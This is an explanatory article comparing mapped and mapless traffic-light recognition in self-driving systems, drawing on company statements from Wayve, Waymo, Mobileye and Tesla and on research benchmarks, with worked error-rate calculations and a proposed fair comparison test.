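The British company Wayve advertises its software as "mapless" on its web page *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere*. According to Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), its model, "like humans", doesn't memorise routes or rely on HD maps. To demonstrate this, the company drove one model in 90 cities in 90 days without retraining it. About 56 of the cities were new to its test fleet, and the company had no earlier data for about 13. By February 2026 the total had passed 500 cities, according to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve.

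These drives are good evidence that one model can handle unfamiliar roads, but weak evidence of how well it handles traffic lights. People supervised the driving, more than 10,000 hours of it in the first 90 cities, and Wayve doesn't report how often they had to step in at a signal.

### The case for keeping the map

People also drive better on roads they know, and Waymo defends its maps on similar grounds. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as another input alongside the sensors, "acting as a mental memory". Waymo finds it most helpful in poor visibility and on complex roads. The map also leaves the car's computer more time to process anything new, such as a temporary stop sign.

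Without a map, a car that detects no signal at a junction may have missed one. In an invented example, a car makes 10,000 approaches to junctions, and 7,000 of them have no signals. On the other 3,000, the software misses every light on one approach in 200, or 15 times. The car therefore detects nothing on 7,015 approaches. If signals are red half the time, about 7.5 of those approaches, or roughly 0.11%, have a red light. If running a red light is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the chance of a red light exceeds about 0.1%, so it should stop at every junction where it detects no signal. With a correct map, it can drive on where there are no signals. Without one, the developer has to reduce the misses well below one in 200 or find other visible clues, such as a stop line or a waiting queue.

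Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, says in *Cloud-Enhanced Driver-Assist* that its system "knows exactly which lights are relevant" at a junction with a separate set of lights for each lane. Mobileye's *AV Maps vs HD Maps* says that a conventional HD map can't show which light applies to a car's path unless someone adds that information.

Mobileye also has an answer to the complaint about cost, which is that ordinary cars with its front camera collect the map data as their owners drive. Mobileye (2026) says the data covers more than 95% of public roads in the United States and Europe, and that over 8 million vehicles contribute data from 34 billion miles in a year. Those roads total very roughly 8 million miles, so if all the driving took place there, contributing cars would pass each point about 12 times a day on average, with far more passes at busy junctions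 and far fewer on country lanes. This weakens the argument that maps confine a car to a few surveyed cities, and probably also the argument that they go out of date, although Mobileye doesn't say how soon a changed signal reaches the map.

A map made this way can repeat the camera software's mistakes, so it is a less independent check than a survey that people have reviewed. Traffic can reveal an error such as a shop sign mapped as a traffic light, because cars don't stop for the sign. Mobileye records typical driving paths and speeds, but it doesn't say whether it uses them to check signals.

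### Choosing the relevant signal by sight

A car without a map has to work out from its cameras where the lanes and signals are, what the signals show and which of them govern its movement. The last step is the hardest on roads like the avenue in Vitória, which has separate signals for each group of lanes.

Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control is the Tesla feature that mistook the moon for a yellow light. According to Tesla's manual, the car responds to a light straight ahead, which its display shows in bold. It will not slow down for a light in an adjacent lane or at an angle to the camera, which the display shows faded. This rule should exclude many signals for other lanes, but it could also exclude the relevant signal if it stands well to one side.

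*TLD-READY* describes a network by Langenberg and colleagues that uses richer clues, the positions of traffic lights, lane lines and painted arrows, to indicate the part of the image where the relevant lights are. However, people had marked those positions by hand, which nobody can do for a car on the road. Trinci and colleagues trained networks to decide from successive images whether the car should stop, without identifying individual lights. That may be enough for a red light straight ahead, but it doesn't indicate to the planner which movements are allowed.

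### Using the arrows painted on the road

In *TLD-READY* (2024), the Karlsruhe group behind the ATLAS images objected that maps limit a car to annotated streets, and that few maps include the mounting heights needed to project signals into the image. Its method instead starts from the arrows painted on the lanes, which are larger than traffic lights and easier to see. The arrow for the car's own lane also tends to be near the middle of the image.

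A detector first finds the arrows on the road and sorts them into five types, such as left or straight-and-right. A small classifier then judges whether each arrow is for the car's lane, using the arrow's type, the size and position of its bounding box, and its distance from the middle of the image. Finally, the software matches the arrows to the pictograms on the traffic lights, and counts a light as relevant if it matches an arrow for the car's lane. A right arrow on the road matches a right arrow on a light, or a plain disc if no light has a right arrow.

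When the car is too close to the stop line to see any arrows, or other vehicles are covering them, the software relies on the relevant arrows it found earlier. If all the visible lights show the same state, it doesn't have to choose between them.

The researchers labelled arrows in about 11,000 training images and 3,000 test images from the DriveU collection. Their detector found 90% of the arrows, with a precision of 92%. They report that the classifier judged relevance correctly for 96% of arrows, which is not the same as 96% of traffic lights. The classifier works only on arrows the detector has found, so the system probably found and correctly judged about 86% of all arrows (0.90 × 0.96). The matching step can add errors, for example when two lanes have separate signals that both show plain discs. Looking back at earlier images should recover some missed arrows.

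The group then tested the software on ten drives in Karlsruhe. It nearly always identified the colours correctly, but the relevance classifier gave poor results. The classifier had learned where relevant arrows appear in the DriveU images, and they probably appeared elsewhere in the research car's images. The detector also produced many false detections, particularly on streets with no traffic lights in view. A position filter would have discarded all the false detections on those streets.

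Further training on 9,000 images of the same city raised the detector's mAP on images from the drives from 0.28 to 0.959. The 600 test images came from a separate drive in a different season, so the detector had not simply learned one day's lighting. But a developer who needs thousands of labelled images from each new city still has to do local preparation, just of a different kind from mapping. By 2025 the group's car was using a map of the signals.

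### One output for each manoeuvre

Zou and colleagues leave out the matching rules and train one network to predict a colour and a "stop" or "go" for each of the four movements. The network detects the traffic lights and produces a summary of the whole scene. For each movement, it learns how much weight to give the summary and each detected light. The output for a left turn, for instance, might depend mostly on a light with a left arrow.

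The benchmark has 23,904 training images and 5,147 validation images, taken from the public OpenLane-V2 collection. The researchers used the collection's existing labels, which link signals to lanes, to work out the correct output for each movement. When the car is driving, the network gets only the image. The table gives results for one of the benchmark's two parts.

| System | Correct "stop" or "go" | Wrong "go" when forbidden | Wrong "stop" when allowed |
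|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' network | 93.6% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Swin-Tiny, a general image network | 92.7% | 18.3% | 3.9% |
| *TLD-READY* | 91.9% | 30.2% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained for the task | 91.3% | 28.1% | 2.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, not trained for it | 67.0% | 36.0% | 32.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, not trained for it | 62.5% | 1.3% | 48.8% |

The last three are language models that accept images. The smallest of them has 7 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, while Zou and colleagues' network has about 50 million, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

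The accuracies in the first column look better than they are. Let s be the share of cases in which the correct output was "stop". The first row's overall error rate of 6.44% must then equal

13.72% × s + 4.16% × (1 − s),

which gives an s of about 24%. A program that always answered "go" would therefore be right 76% of the time, more often than two of the language models. The network got all four movements right in 80.3% of images.

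If a wrong "go" is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong "stop", even the best network here does worse than a program that always answers "stop". In 100 outputs, the network wrongly gives "go" about 3.3 times, which is as bad as 3,300 needless stops, while the program makes 76 needless stops. A car can't drive by always stopping, but the comparison shows how much a mapless system must improve, by combining images and using other checks, before it can go on green.

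The benchmark's labels can also teach a network to output "go" when it can't find the relevant signal. Movements that no signal controls are labelled "none", which counts as "go", and annotators also chose "none" when they couldn't reliably tell which signal applied. A car with a map of signals does the opposite by default, slowing when it doesn't see a light that the map shows. Zou and colleagues expect the planner to combine the network's output with the road layout and other information, which could restore some of that caution.

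The test doesn't measure how well a system avoids mistaking look-alikes for traffic lights. The researchers kept images taken near junctions with signals and removed ordinary stretches of road, so the test has no scenes such as a low moon over a motorway. None of the systems they compared uses a map made in advance.

### From images to driving in one model

An end-to-end system turns raw camera images directly into steering and speed. It may never output "red light" as a separate result, so if the car brakes for no apparent reason, engineers can't easily tell whether it mistook a billboard for a signal. Waymo cites this difficulty as its reason for avoiding a purely end-to-end design. Its software uses a few large models, but a separate safety layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

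Large models that combine images and language could also help with look-alikes. They are trained on far more than driving footage, so they might recognise that the traffic lights on a truck are cargo or that a stop sign is part of an advertisement. Waymo uses such a model to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer's hand signals at a collision. But the company considers these models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging where things are. Distant signals are a particular problem because a model can't interpret a lamp it hasn't detected.

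*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* presents TLS-Assist, which tries to fix this by adding a conventional detector to a language model that drives. The detector looks for traffic lights and signs, and the software turns its detections into a short text, such as "Red light ahead, stop the vehicle!", and adds that to the model's input.

TLS-Assist chooses the relevant signal by taking the state that most of the detected lights show. If there is no majority, red takes precedence. This works where all the lights show the same state, but a car turning left at a junction with three green lights for traffic going straight and one red left-turn arrow would get the message for green.

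The software then combines the last three images. It weights them 3, 2 and 1, newest first, and multiplies each weight by 3 for red, 2 for green, 1 for yellow and 0 for no detection. If one red image follows two green ones, red scores 3 × 3 = 9 and green scores (2 + 1) × 2 = 6, so the message changes to red at once. If one green image follows two red ones, green scores 6 and red scores 9, so green has to appear twice. This caution is sensible for real signals, but it makes the system more sensitive to look-alikes. Because an image with no detection scores nothing, a glint mistaken for a red light in one image produces a red message for three. The trial period in *aUToLights* would have removed that false detection.

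The researchers tested TLS-Assist with two language-model drivers in CARLA, a driving simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic violation.

| Driver | Alone | With light recogniser | With light and sign recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 40.4 | 46.1 (+14%) | 42.6 (+5%) |
| BEVDriver | 44.7 | 48.7 (+9%) | 48.1 (+8%) |

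The light recogniser alone produced the largest gain, 14%. With both recognisers, LMDrive ran fewer red lights than with only one, but its overall score was lower. The researchers suspect that redundant or conflicting messages made it harder for the model to identify the relevant information. They averaged three runs of each test and note that scores for these driving models vary with the hardware, so the smaller differences may mean little.

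With both recognisers, red-light violations fell by 28% for LMDrive and 56% for BEVDriver. With the light recogniser alone, they fell by 13% and 64% respectively. An explicit signal reading therefore helps a model that is supposed to learn everything from images, though many violations remained. The results don't show whether the recogniser gave the wrong message or the driving model failed to act on the right one. On its own, LMDrive completed only about half of its routes on average, so these results are a poor guide to what a commercial end-to-end system can do. The researchers report no test with look-alikes.

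### How mapless the cars are

Cars differ in how much information they have about a street beforehand. Karpathy described a Tesla in 2021 as working everything out "for the first time, in the car". Tesla's manual tells owners to download the latest maps before using Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control. The feature relies mainly on the cameras, but it also uses GPS data and is more accurate with recent map data. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* gives the same advice for the newer system.

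Tesla's map evidently contains some signals, because Tesla warns that even the latest version "does not include all traffic lights and stop signs". Tesla adds that the car may therefore ignore a junction that a tree or a large vehicle hides from the cameras. The car can use the map to stop at a T-junction, but may fail to stop if the map omits the junction. It therefore depends on a correct map, as a Waymo car does, but for a smaller part of the task.

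Tesla says that Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control "works best on roads that are frequently driven by Tesla vehicles", but doesn't explain why. Passing cars may supply data for the map, or the detector may have trained on more images from those roads. Either way, the feature benefits from knowledge of particular places, which a system that drove purely by sight wouldn't have. Tesla asks drivers in countries new to Full Self-Driving to be especially careful because the software needs time to adapt to local infrastructure. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns all drivers that the system may not always obey traffic controls or choose the proper lane.

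| Company | What the car has beforehand | What it still does by sight |
|---|---|---|
| Wayve | No HD map | Finds, reads and selects signals |
| Tesla | Map data with some signals and stop signs | Finds most signals, reads and selects them |
| Mobileye | Crowdsourced map that links lights to lanes | Reads signals, notices changes |
| Waymo | HD map, which it keeps updated | Reads signals, notices changes |

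The table simplifies what the companies publish. None of them explains in detail how its software resolves a conflict between camera and map. The US regulator has asked Tesla that question in its red-light investigation.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to compare mapped and mapless systems on the same look-alikes. The companies' own records can't show how much maps help, because Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and remote staff. If they make fewer mistakes at signals than Teslas do, the map may not be the reason. Zhao and colleagues find that current benchmarks are poor at testing relations between objects, such as which signal belongs to which lane.

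A fair test would run the same cameras and detector over the same streets, with and without the map. The mapless version should get the best available network for choosing the relevant signal, since a detector alone would be too easy to beat. The mapped version should face realistic faults, including outdated entries, errors in the car's position, and temporary signals missing from the map.

The recordings would need to include billboards, shop signs, brake lamps, the low moon and traffic lights carried as cargo, by day and night. Some of these objects should be near real signals, where the map helps least. The recordings should be video, because both kinds of system combine successive images. The researchers would have to set the thresholds so that both versions miss the same share of real signals, then count phantom stops and false greens separately.

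They would also need many look-alikes. Suppose the mapless version stops for one in 100 and the mapped version for one in 1,000. In 100 encounters, we would expect 1 and 0.1 phantom stops, and chance could easily reverse that order. In 3,000 encounters, we would expect 30 and 3, a clear difference. The encounters should be in different places, because 100 passes of one billboard mostly test the same mistake.

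Finally, the test streets must not appear in the training images of either version. A network trained repeatedly on a street may learn where its signals are, in which case even the version without a map would in effect have one.
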